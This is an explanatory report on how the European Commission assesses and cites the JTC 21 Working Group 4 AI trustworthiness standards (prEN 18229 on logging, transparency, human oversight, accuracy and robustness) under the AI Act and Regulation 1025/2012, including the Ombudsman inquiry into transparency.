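# How CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 Working Group 4 standards are assessed by the European Commission and cited in the Official Journal

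## What citation does, and which Working Group 4 standards are meant for it

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its heaviest duties fall on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance, rank job applicants or perform a safety function in a machine. A provider is the company or public body that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for high-risk systems, from risk management to accuracy and cybersecurity, but leave most of the engineering open. Article 14, for instance, obliges providers to design systems that people can oversee effectively, but it contains no test for effective oversight.

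European standards supply that kind of detail. CEN and its counterpart for electrical engineering, CENELEC, write them. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. In June 2021 the two organisations set up a joint technical committee for AI, JTC 21. Its Working Group 4, on "foundational and societal aspects", is drafting the AI trustworthiness framework, a series numbered prEN 18229. The prefix "prEN" marks a public draft, and "EN" marks a finished European standard.

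A finished standard has no special standing under the AI Act until the European Commission cites it, which means publishing its reference in the Official Journal of the European Union through an implementing decision. A system that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, so authorities must treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers until someone shows otherwise.

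### Who writes the rules and who decides

The AI Act belongs to the New Legislative Framework, the system of EU product law that also governs toys, lifts and medical devices. Under this system, legislators set only "essential requirements", the results a product must achieve, and standards offer technical ways to achieve them. This approach dates from 1985, when the European Community stopped trying to write every technical detail into its directives.

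The Commission first adopts a standardisation request, a decision asking CEN and CENELEC to write standards for specific legal requirements. The two bodies can decline. If they accept, experts from industry, research and civil society write a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard produced at the Commission's request to support an EU law.

Under Article 10(5) and (6) of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012, the general EU law on standardisation, the Commission then assesses whether the document complies with the request and publishes the reference if the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover. The Commission can therefore decline to cite a standard even if the national members of CEN and CENELEC adopted it by a comfortable majority. Companies may buy and use an uncited standard, but it gives them no presumption of conformity.

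Some critics object to this division of labour because it gives private bodies a large part in deciding what the law requires in practice. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group concerned with the transparency and inclusiveness of AI standard-setting, complained to the European Ombudsman about the Commission. The Commission's own concern is that standard-setting is too slow. In October 2026 it proposed clearer deadlines for the standards it requests and a role for other standards organisations, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The 2012 Regulation governs the work of JTC 21 until Parliament and Council adopt that proposal.

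### What the presumption gives a provider

Under Article 40(1) of the AI Act, high-risk systems that conform to cited harmonised standards, or to parts of them, are presumed to meet the Act's requirements for such systems, "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus" that revised much of the Act in July 2026, added a subparagraph to Article 40(2) but did not change Article 40(1).

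A provider that builds to a draft standard, or to a finished one that has not yet been cited, may still end up with a lawful system, but it has to prove compliance by its own arguments. After citation, a system that follows the standard is presumed to conform, and public authorities have to prove that it does not, as the European Commission explains in its guidance on AI Act standards. The presumption is rebuttable, so an authority can still act against the provider if, for example, it finds the system's logs useless for tracing a failure.

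The words "to the extent" limit the presumption to the requirements that the standard covers. A standard on logging gives no presumption about data quality, and one that covers half of an article gives a presumption only for that half. Annex ZA, a table at the back of a harmonised standard, shows which legal provisions each clause supports. The drafts on logging and on human oversight both contain one, with a heading that refers to the essential requirements "aimed to be covered". The heading says "aimed" because the table records what the drafters claim, and the Commission decides whether the clauses support that claim. If a standard covers a requirement only in part, its annex must also identify what is missing. A compliance team should therefore read Annex ZA before the body of the standard, because a provider can follow every clause and still have legal requirements to meet.

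Using a standard remains voluntary after it is cited. A provider may meet Articles 9 to 15 by other means, but must then describe its solutions in detail in the technical documentation. For most of the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring, the provider checks its own system whether or not it uses a cited standard.

The biometric systems covered by point 1 of Annex III are the exception. These are systems for remote biometric identification, for sorting people by sensitive characteristics, and for emotion recognition. Under Article 43(1), a provider that has fully applied the cited harmonised standards may either assess the system itself or use a notified body, an independent assessment organisation designated by a member state. A provider that has applied the standards only in part, or not at all, must use a notified body. A provider must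 also use one while the standards do not exist, unless the Commission has adopted common specifications, its own substitute rules. Citation of the Working Group 4 standards therefore affects whether a maker of face recognition software needs an outside assessment before selling its product.

A similar condition applies to manufacturers under older EU safety laws, some of which let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. Where the product contains high-risk AI, the amended Article 43(3) allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Anyone checking these provisions needs a text that includes the 2026 changes, such as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

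### The Working Group 4 standards

Many descriptions of the trustworthiness framework are out of date. In February 2026, the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* still listed two parts: prEN 18229-1 on logging, transparency and human oversight, and prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness. The working group has since divided the same material into five parts.

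| Draft | Current title | AI Act provision | Item in the Commission's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Article 12 | 3 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Article 13 | 4 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Article 14 | 5 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Article 15(3) | 6 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Article 15(4) | 7 |

The first three titles appear in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July 2026 data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. DIN, the German standards body, lists the other two as Working Group 4 projects that began on 4 August 2026, in its entries *AI trustworthiness framework* (for accuracy) and a separate one for robustness. Because of the renumbering, searching by number can mislead. "prEN 18229-2" now refers to transparency, but in documents from before spring 2026 it refers to accuracy and robustness, and an older DIN catalogue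 entry still has the accuracy and robustness title.

According to StandICT.eu's catalogue entry, *AI trustworthiness framework*, Part 2 covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for the transparency of AI systems. It is primarily for organizations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. DIN's entry for human oversight and StandICT.eu's entry for accuracy give the same scope, except for the subject.

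The logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), shows most clearly how closely a part follows its article. It went out for comment in May 2026. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to automatically record events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer (the organisation using the system) monitor its operation. The draft has a subclause for each of these purposes. For remote biometric identification, Article 12 also requires the logs to include at least the period of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Four further subclauses cover these items in the same order.

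The human oversight draft shows a similar fit. According to the contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It also has clauses on automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), on interpreting outputs, and on functions to disregard, override or reverse a result or bring the system to a safe state. Article 14(4) names almost all of these abilities. However, matching headings are weak evidence of coverage, since the Commission has to judge what each clause requires.

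Splitting the framework into five standards means that each can be cited in the Official Journal at a different time. A provider could have a presumption of conformity with Article 12 while the accuracy standard is still in draft. Under the old plan, a defect in the clauses on human oversight could have delayed a document that also covered logging. The drawback is that each standard covers less. Article 15 needs at least three, including one on cybersecurity from Working Group 5, and the Commission's request requires CEN and CENELEC to keep the three coherent.

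Article 12 may need two standards. The logging draft, prEN 18229-1, makes ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, a normative reference, so some or all of that standard's content counts as part of the draft's requirements. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists Working Group 3 as the drafting group for the European version. In its newsletter, ETUC expects that standard to support Article 12 "at least in part", if the Commission assesses it positively. Under the Commission's request, a standard that depends on another must state this clearly and may not claim to cover legal requirements that the other covers. Providers should therefore compare the two Annex ZA tables before they rely on prEN 18229-1 alone for logging.

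Two other documents are easily mistaken for part of the group's work for citation. EN 18274:2026, on the competence of professional AI ethicists, comes from Working Group 4, and CEN and CENELEC have already published it, but there is no sign that anyone intends it for citation. It describes the knowledge, skills and attitudes of a person, whereas Articles 9 to 15 concern AI systems, and none of the ten areas in the Commission's request deals with ethicists. The bias standard, prEN 18283, belongs to Working Group 3, even though its topic sounds "societal". That group handles engineering aspects and is also writing the standard on dataset quality.

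### The request that counts

The Commission first asked for AI standards in May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal, in Implementing Decision C(2023)3215, better known as M/593. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), numbered C(2025)3871 or M/613, repealed and replaced that decision. The Commission's stated reasons were that the request had to reflect the final text of the Act and that CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays in September 2024.

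The old request number, M/593, may still be in use because the ten areas of work stayed the same. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*, a call for experts, matches the trustworthiness framework to items 3 to 7 of M/593, which have the same numbers in the new request, M/613. Legally, M/613 replaces M/593, although CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls it an "amendment". The difference matters because the Commission assesses each standard against its request. Annex II of the 2025 decision ties the work to the articles of the adopted Act, and every harmonised standard written under that decision must refer to it. A gap analysis based on M/593 would measure the drafts against requirements that no longer apply.

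The new deadline, 31 August 2025, was only about ten weeks after the decision, and CEN and CENELEC missed it. The decision expires on 28 February 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records that EN 18286, a standard from the same request, was cited in October 2026.

### Why a cited standard is more than a private document

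Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union show why the Commission's decision matters so much. The earlier one, *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (C-613/14, 2016), involved an Irish contractor that had used crushed stone from Irish Asphalt in a Dublin youth centre. The building developed cracks, which the contractor blamed on pyrite in the stone. The contract dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such material, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret a text that a private body had written.

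The Court held that it could, because a harmonised standard whose reference the Commission has published forms part of EU law. It reasoned that such a standard has legal effect because it determines whether a product benefits from the presumption. The Court also stressed that the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the process, and that the standard has no such effect before publication. If citation makes a private text part of EU law, the Commission cannot treat the assessment under Regulation 1025/2012 as a formality. However, the presumption did not bind the Irish courts when they decided, under ordinary sales law, whether the stone was of merchantable quality. By the same logic, an AI provider's compliance with a cited standard would not by itself defeat a customer's claim for breach of contract.

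In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (C-588/21 P, 2024), two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on the release of nickel. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the General Court upheld the refusal. On appeal, the Court of Justice annulled the refusal. It held that there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, because cited standards form part of EU law and citizens must be able to find out what the law requires of them and of others.

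The Commission acknowledged the judgment in its 2025 request, noting that people may seek access to the resulting AI standards under the EU's rules on public documents. The ruling gives people a right to ask for the text but does not oblige CEN and CENELEC to post it online. It did not concern drafts, and JTC 21's ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements. An outsider who wants to judge prEN 18229 before citation therefore has to work from the enquiry drafts that national standards bodies sell, or take part through one of those bodies.

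## Who checks a draft, and at which steps

A successful vote by the national standards bodies does not bind the Commission. Legal checks therefore take place before each vote, while the committee can still change the text.

| Step | Who decides | What can send the draft back |
|---|---|---|
| Working group draft | Working Group 4 writes the text, and JTC 21 decides when it is ready | Comments from the CEN-CENELEC Management Centre |
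| Submission for assessment before enquiry | An assessor reports for the Commission | Negative comments from the assessor |
| Enquiry | National standards bodies | A negative vote |
| Comment resolution | Working Group 4 and JTC 21 | Technical changes, which make a Formal Vote necessary |
| Formal Vote, where one takes place | National standards bodies | A negative assessment, which suspends the vote, or a negative vote |
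| Publication and offer for citation | CEN and CENELEC | A late technical change, which needs a decision by their technical boards |
| Final assessment | Commission | A mismatch with the request or with the legal requirements |
| Implementing decision and publication in the L series | Commission | Afterwards, a formal objection from a member state or the European Parliament |

### From the working group to the Official Journal

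In most product sectors, a HAS consultant, an outside expert whom a contractor hires, checks drafts for the Commission. For AI standards, the Commission uses its own staff instead.

CENELEC's *HAS assessment process (Innovative process)* describes the process in force since August 2022. When a committee considers a text technically ready for enquiry, it sends this "mature draft" to the CEN-CENELEC Management Centre, the central office of the two organisations. The Centre has 15 working days to compare the draft with a checklist that the standards bodies share with the Commission. The committee then has four weeks to revise the draft. It must accept comments about drafting rules and references to other standards, and must justify rejecting any others. The Centre then passes the text to the contractor, which normally has 35 calendar days to return the consultant's report. If everyone takes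 the full time, these checks add about twelve weeks before the enquiry.

If the consultant finds a draft "compliant" and the Commission agrees, the Commission can normally cite the standard. After a finding of "lack of compliance", citation is unlikely without changes, although the Commission can sometimes cite a standard with a notice attached. Consultants may use a third finding, "conditional compliance", only for problems with the dates of references to linked standards.

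The logging draft, prEN 18229-1, could face the problem described in that last verdict because it relies on ISO/IEC 24970. The procedure allows a draft to refer to another draft only if both are at the same stage and the committee submits them together. If ISO/IEC 24970 falls behind, the logging standard may have to wait for it.

During the enquiry, national standards bodies collect comments on the public draft and vote. Anyone can comment, including people with no seat in JTC 21. The consultant assesses the text a second time, and the Management Centre adds the report to the voting documents. A negative report at this point does not delay the vote, and the working group resolves it along with the other comments.

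After a positive enquiry, the committee may decide by simple majority to skip the Formal Vote. It can do so only if it makes no technical changes and the last assessment was favourable, or if it can resolve the consultant's objections. CEN and CENELEC's October 2025 measures to speed up the AI standards use this shortcut, but a draft that needs substantial revision after the enquiry does not meet CENELEC's ordinary conditions for skipping the vote.

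If there is a Formal Vote, the committee repeats the quality check and the assessment beforehand. A negative assessment now suspends the vote. The committee has four weeks to decide whether to meet the consultant or challenge the assessment, and the contractor must answer a challenge within 21 days. If the committee can correct the text within seven weeks, the vote goes ahead. If it needs longer, it must request a further check, the "last confirmatory assessment", which takes up to another 35 days. In exceptional cases, the Management Centre can bring the committee, the consultant and the Commission together.

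If all of this fails, the technical board of the standards organisation must approve one of three options: temporarily removing the standard's link to the legislation and starting an amendment, removing the link permanently, or abandoning the project. Removing the link means deleting Annex ZA, so a new EN without that annex is not yet a candidate for citation.

A positive Formal Vote leads to ratification. After that, even a limited technical change needs a decision by the technical board, which may also order a second vote. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard and offer it to the Commission for citation. The Commission completes its assessment under Article 10 of Regulation 1025/2012 and, if satisfied, adopts an implementing decision. It now publishes these decisions in the L series of the Official Journal, which contains legislation. References used to appear in the C series, which contains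 communications. The Commission counts this move among the changes it made after the *James Elliott* judgment.

The Commission cites a particular edition of a standard. If CEN and CENELEC publish a revised standard, the older edition continues to give the presumption of conformity until the Commission cites the new one. Under Article 11 of the Regulation, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a cited standard that it believes does not fully satisfy the legal requirements. The Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

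### The record of the outside consultants

The consultants' assessments have often been late and often negative. CEN's *The functioning of the HAS system* (2023) records questions and answers from a webinar for standards committees. The previous contract had ended in early 2022 and the next one, with the accounting firm Ernst & Young, did not start until that August, so requests piled up. Some participants had waited a year or more for a report that should take 35 days. The organisers replied that most reports had arrived on time before the interruption and that the backlog was shrinking.

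Two participants cited a compliance rate of 19%, and one of them described it as the rate at the first step. The organisers did not dispute the figure and promised more training, a new checklist and an additional check by the Management Centre. The figure, which covers many sectors, suggests that technical experts working without help seldom produce a text that satisfies a legal reviewer on the first attempt. It does not mean that the Commission refused four standards in five, because committees can revise a draft after a bad report.

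A standard could also go uncited because of delays, even without a negative assessment. A member of CENELEC's committee on household appliances said the committee was publishing more than 80 projects without the link to legislation after waiting months for assessments. Another participant had received a last confirmatory assessment with objections that were not in earlier reports. The organisers said that they tried to keep the same consultant on each draft throughout, but that the workload had recently made this impossible.

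The Commission regards the late discovery of defects as a weakness of the system. In its reply of 12 February 2026 to the European Ombudsman, it said that it was common under the external consultants for a standard offered for citation to have problems serious enough to cause rejection or another round of revision. It cited its June 2025 evaluation of Regulation 1025/2012 in support.

### Why the Commission assesses AI standards itself

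The Commission can use consultants when it lacks the expertise to assess a standard, but it told the Ombudsman that it has the expertise for the AI Act. Two units of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the Act, will assess the standards with support from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. They will use the checklist written for HAS consultants, which a dozen officials already used to review all the drafts in February 2025.

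The Commission also follows the drafting from within JTC 21, where seven of its officials are registered as "European Counsellors", observers without a vote. Five come from the AI Office's unit for regulation and compliance. The other two, who are less active, work on cybersecurity policy and on coordinating digital standards. The Commission's representatives attend plenary, working group and task group meetings, explain what the Act requires and comment on drafts, but they do not write the text.

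A Commission official who knows the Act can object to a Working Group 4 clause on human oversight months before the enquiry. HAS consultants could not do this, because they see the draft at fixed points and may attend a meeting only to clarify a report or pass on Commission guidance. The Commission intervened early in this way on quality management, when it concluded that an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, could not support Article 17. EN 18286, the European standard written for that article, has since been cited in the Official Journal. One success in another working group is limited evidence, but it shows that a standard assessed in-house can be cited.

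Officials who advise on a draft lose some of their distance from it. At the 2023 webinar, a participant suggested that more drafts would pass if consultants joined the drafting sessions. The organisers refused, saying that nobody who has co-drafted a standard can assess it independently. The Ernst & Young contract expressly forbade it, and CENELEC's procedure also keeps consultants out of consensus-building. The Commission's officials comply with the ban on drafting, but they advise on the text continuously, and the unit that supplies most of the observers is also one of the two that will assess the finished standard. Officials who have told a working group that a clause is adequate may find it awkward to reject that clause a year later. They may also read an ambiguous sentence as the group meant it, whereas a company or a court will have only the text to interpret.

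The old system was never fully independent either. Consultants worked for the Commission, which could disregard their reports, so the final judgement was always political as well as technical. But AI standards lose a second reviewer with no stake in the timetable, along with the formal safeguards around that reviewer's work. The Commission mentions neither a 35-day limit nor a procedure for challenging the outcome when it describes its in-house review.

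For someone planning around prEN 18229, the arrangement probably makes a surprise refusal at the end less likely. It also makes informal signals from the Commission's observers more valuable than in other sectors, but those signals mostly stay within JTC 21.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory challenged this closed setting. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) had told the group that it was "not responsible for the content [the standards organisations] produce" or for how they produced it. The Commission said its power was to review the finished standards and decide whether to endorse them. The group found this hard to reconcile with *James Elliott*, in which the Court of Justice had relied on the Commission's supervision of the process.

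In its complaint of July 2025, it argued that texts with legal effect must follow the principles of the rule of law, including openness. It asked the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, which would mean publishing the experts' affiliations, making consultants name their clients, opening minutes and working documents to the public, and improving the balance of interests. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, opened an inquiry in September 2025 and asked how the Commission meets its duty of "detailed monitoring".

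The Commission's reply was less dismissive than its answer of January 2025. It accepted responsibility for monitoring the work and checking the final drafts, but maintained that the standards organisations are responsible for technical content. It conceded little on access to documents. It argued that a draft has no legal effect before citation, so the Court's ruling on public access to harmonised standards does not extend to drafts, agendas or minutes. It also argued that releasing preparatory texts would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

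The Commission said it did not have the experts' affiliations. The online platform for JTC 21 shows only which national body appointed an expert, and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else attended or whom they work for. Five officials from the AI Office's regulation unit can open the committee's folders on that platform. The public therefore depends on the Commission, which can read the working papers but cannot readily tell from the membership list who employs the people who wrote them.

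The two sides also disagreed about who dominates the committee. Euronews (2025) reported Corporate Europe Observatory's count of 143 JTC 21 members, of whom 55% represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. The Commission pointed to a questionnaire launched in March 2025 by the committee's own inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. These figures conflict less than they appear to, because the questionnaire covered the working groups and a freelance adviser could count as a consultancy in one tally and as an independent in the other. Neither tally measures how much of the text each group writes.

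The Commission defended a large role for industry because companies will use the standards and have much of the technical knowledge. It also listed its support for other groups. It pays ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000. ANEC has experts in every JTC 21 working group, so consumers are represented in Working Group 4.

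By April 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, thought the Commission's supervisory role had become clearer but the question of transparency was still unresolved. In her letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court had never decided whether an overriding public interest could also require disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting on whether the Commission has legal means to demand more openness from the standards organisations.

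Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and the standards undergo "meaningful substantive review" before the Commission approves them. She nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use its available means to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), which announced the outcome two days later, put this request first.

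The decision removes one possible source of delay, because the Commission does not have to redesign its assessment before citing more AI standards. It resolves less for outsiders who want to see how the standards are drafted, because an Ombudsman's suggestions do not bind the Commission and only the Court can decide whether the public interest in disclosure extends to a working group's minutes.

### Proposals to change who assesses

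ANEC wants to replace the consultants in every sector. CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* summarises ANEC's call for a permanent, multidisciplinary assessment structure within the Commission, which would keep final responsibility for compliance with EU law and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. The AI Office's arrangement partly meets this call, since officials do the assessing. But it serves one law, and the Commission has described its expertise mainly in terms of AI and standardisation. A multidisciplinary body could include people who know how a human oversight clause works in practice for a rejected job applicant. It would also address the concern about assessors' distance from the drafting if its staff did not sit in the drafting meetings, though the summary does not cover this.

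On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 one. The Brussels Times reported that the Commission wants to cut the average time to make a standard from six years to four. The proposal would also clarify when the Commission may use common specifications as a back-up, allow wider use of outside technical specifications under set conditions, and let "interim outputs" support conformity. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) adds that smaller companies would be better represented.

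The change on interim outputs could matter most to providers. If they could use an intermediate text to support a claim of conformity before citation, they would have less reason to wait for the last implementing decision. The size of this effect would depend on whether the text gave a full presumption of conformity or only counted as evidence, and on who had to approve it first.

Common specifications would give the Commission more leverage over a slow or defective standard. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any for the AI Act, but would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment. It preferred guidance for filling gaps caused by delay. Clearer rules on common specifications would make them a more credible alternative to standards, which could encourage committees to fix defects sooner. Such rules could also move more technical rule-making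 from the standards bodies to the Commission.

*Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), an analysis for the advocacy group OpenForum Europe, lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards among the reasons for the reform. According to its outline, the proposal includes new transparency and inclusivity requirements, a Chief Standardisation Officer and a Centre of Excellence on European Standardisation. The Centre sounds closer to ANEC's permanent structure than to a pool of contractors, but its name alone does not show that it would assess drafts.

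Since the proposal is not yet law, the first editions of the Working Group 4 standards will probably be assessed under the 2012 Regulation, with the AI Office as reviewer.

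## What the Commission tests, and when it can refuse citation

Under Article 10 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), a standard must pass two tests before the Commission cites it. Under Article 10(5), the Commission and the standards bodies together check whether the standard complies with the Commission's request. Under Article 10(6), a harmonised standard must satisfy the legal requirements it aims to cover. If it does, the Commission "shall publish" the reference "without delay".

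The word "shall" means the Commission cannot withhold citation merely because it prefers another engineering solution. It has discretion in judging whether the standard satisfies the requirements.

Together, the tests make it hard for a committee to get a standard through by limiting what it claims to cover. A human oversight standard that claimed to cover only one paragraph of Article 14 might satisfy Article 10(6), since it would meet the requirements it claimed to cover. But it would have trouble satisfying Article 10(5), because the request calls for specifications that cover the whole of Article 14.

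### What the 2025 request requires

For four of the five Working Group 4 subjects, the only specific requirement in the European Commission's 2025 request is that the specifications "comprehensively cover all elements" of the relevant provision. The request gives more detail only for the fifth, accuracy. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), is the best source for a fuller idea of what a reviewer might expect. It gives the personal views of its seven authors, but the JRC will help to assess the standards.

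| Subject | The request | The JRC brief |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | All elements of Article 12 | A minimum set of data, such as timestamps, versions and user actions, and criteria for choosing which events to log |
| Transparency | All elements of Article 13 | Information on capabilities, limits and risky circumstances, in a form its audience can understand |
| Human oversight | All elements of Article 14 | Rules for selecting, implementing and testing measures, with people taking part in the tests as required |
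| Accuracy | An appropriate level of accuracy, with metrics and levels that providers select, declare, measure and validate | Evidence that the chosen metrics and thresholds are appropriate and effective |
| Robustness | All elements of Article 15(4) | Criteria for choosing measures, and the conditions under which providers must test them |

General requirements apply to all five parts. The specifications must be detailed enough to ensure compliance and, where applicable, include test methods with "objectively verifiable criteria". Definitions may not contradict those in the Act. Readers must be able to tell which clauses they need for legal compliance. The standards must also reflect the state of the art, which here means accepted good practice, so they need not include experimental research. Because one standard has to cover very different systems, it must at least offer manufacturers a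 range of technical options.

The annex also refers to sector-specific oversight requirements in its Section 2.5, but that section contains none. The cross-reference may be left over from the 2023 request. Working Group 4 therefore has less guidance on oversight than on accuracy, although oversight is arguably harder to test.

In the request, "accuracy" means a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for. Statistical accuracy is only one possible measure. A tool that ranks job applicants might match past recruiters' choices 95% of the time and still be poor at finding suitable people.

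The European Commission's *Verification of conditions for the publication of references of harmonised standards* (2016), internal guidance for officials, lists as a possible defect that a standard provides an assessment method without specifying the result to be achieved. Yet the JRC brief states that a standard may not be able to set thresholds for every high-risk system. The accuracy standard, prEN 18229-4, will therefore probably need binding criteria for choosing a threshold, so that a provider cannot simply declare whatever score its system reaches.

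### The checklist as a list of grounds for refusal

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission singled out criteria 1.2.13 to 1.2.18 of the HAS consultants' checklist. The defects in the right-hand column below are hypothetical.

| Criterion | What a standard must do | A defect that could justify refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2.13 | Be coherent with EU legislation | A clause lets providers leave out a log entry that Article 12 requires |
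| 1.2.14 | Leave no room for arbitrary choices | Each provider decides what "sufficient" robustness means |
| 1.2.15 and 1.2.16 | Avoid interpreting legal requirements or repeating them unsuitably | A clause redefines "deployer", or copies Article 13 without adding technical content |
| 1.2.17 | Contain reproducible and appropriate tests | Two laboratories follow the same test on the same system and reach opposite results |
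| 1.2.18 | Set requirements for the product's design and properties | A clause prescribes the qualifications or staffing of a company |

The ban on interpretation is difficult for Working Group 4 to follow because Article 14 is abstract, and turning it into engineering requirements involves deciding, to some extent, what it means. The 2016 guidance reduces this difficulty because it mainly concerns interpretations outside the scope of the request, such as new readings of legal definitions or of the rules on conformity assessment. A committee can specify how fast a stop function must work, but it goes too far if it also decides who is legally responsible for activating it.

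### An invented clause on human oversight

JTC 21's working drafts are confidential, so the clause below is invented.

> *Invented clause, vague version:* In accordance with Article 14, the provider shall ensure that suitably qualified staff can intervene in the operation of the system in a timely manner where appropriate.

This clause does not contradict the Act, so it may pass criterion 1.2.13, but it fails the others. "Suitably", "timely" and "where appropriate" leave the important choices to the provider, and the clause contains no test. It concerns the qualifications of staff, who will usually work for the deployer. Most of it repeats Article 14(4), which already requires that overseers be able to intervene "as appropriate and proportionate". The reference to Article 14 is also a defect under the 2016 guidance, because the binding part of a standard should not cite legislation.

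> *Invented clause, testable version:* The system shall display a stop control whenever it displays an output. The provider shall use the risk assessment to determine the longest delay between an alert and a safe stop that still prevents the identified harm. Users shall be able to bring the system to its documented safe state within that delay.
>
> *Test:* Twenty people each review 100 cases in random order, and ten of the cases contain a fault that triggers an alert. The participants match the user profile in the instructions for use and have had only the training supplied with the system. The system passes if it reaches the safe state in time in at least 190 of the 200 fault cases.

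In this version, the overseers' competence is a condition of the test, and the provider supplies the training with the product. The subjects are realistic, since the actual draft has clauses on the reaction timeframe, the transition to a safe state, training material and testing for automation bias, according to the contents list published by DIN.

The rewrite would still attract comments. The provider sets the permitted delay, so the standard would need a rule for deriving it from the risk assessment. The 95% pass mark is also open to challenge. Oversight measures should be proportionate to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 14*. A pass mark that is strict for a recruitment tool could be far too low for a machine that can crush a hand.

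The test is also not perfectly reproducible. If the 200 trials were independent, a system with a true success rate of exactly 95% would pass only about 58% of the time, while one with a true rate of 98% would almost always pass. A well-written standard would specify how much uncertainty is acceptable. The test also measures only how people respond to alerts, not whether they would notice an error that triggered none.

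### Oversight depends partly on people

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, treats human oversight as a prime example of a requirement that is both social and technical. It considers tests that range from simple checklists to costly experiments on how well oversight works in practice. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, and two assessors will probably agree about that, but it cannot show whether a tired recruiter will question the system's ranking of applicants. An experiment comes closer to showing this, but its result depends on the participants and their workload. Criterion 1.2.17 calls for tests that are both reproducible and appropriate, and for oversight, improving one of these qualities tends to weaken the other.

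The AI Act addresses part of the problem by dividing responsibility for human oversight between the provider and the deployer. According to guidance on AI in healthcare from the German engineering association VDE, the provider designs a system that people can oversee, and the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Criterion 1.2.18 fits this division. A product standard can require good instructions and a usable interface, but it should not specify whom a hospital employs.

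The oversight draft's contents list includes a clause close to this boundary, "Manual reviewer competency requirements" for remote biometric identification. Under the 2016 guidance, competence requirements for companies or their employees should normally prevent publication. However, Article 14(5) itself requires two people with the necessary competence to verify most such identifications. The clause is probably less likely to prevent citation if it requires the provider to describe the competence that reviewers need than if it sets hiring rules for the police.

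The Commission cited EN 18286, in what Digital Policy Alert lists as Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, even though the standard concerns a provider's organisation and not a product. This is consistent with the limit, because Article 17 regulates the provider's organisation and the Commission had asked for a standard on that. Under the 2016 guidance, management system requirements are a problem only "when not addressed in a request". Working Group 4 has no such request for the organisation of human oversight, so the citation of EN 18286 is weak support for a clause on staffing.

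### Two negative findings

In February 2025, officials from the JRC, the AI Office and the unit that coordinates digital standardisation applied the checklist to all the draft AI standards. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and the standards' structure and scope.

The Commission does not name the drafts or rank the problems in its account, so the account is not evidence that any particular Working Group 4 text would have failed. The findings do match known difficulties in the group's work. The five-part structure, adopted later, separates subjects that once shared a document, though the review may not have prompted the change. The split also creates more links between standards, and so more places where they can conflict.

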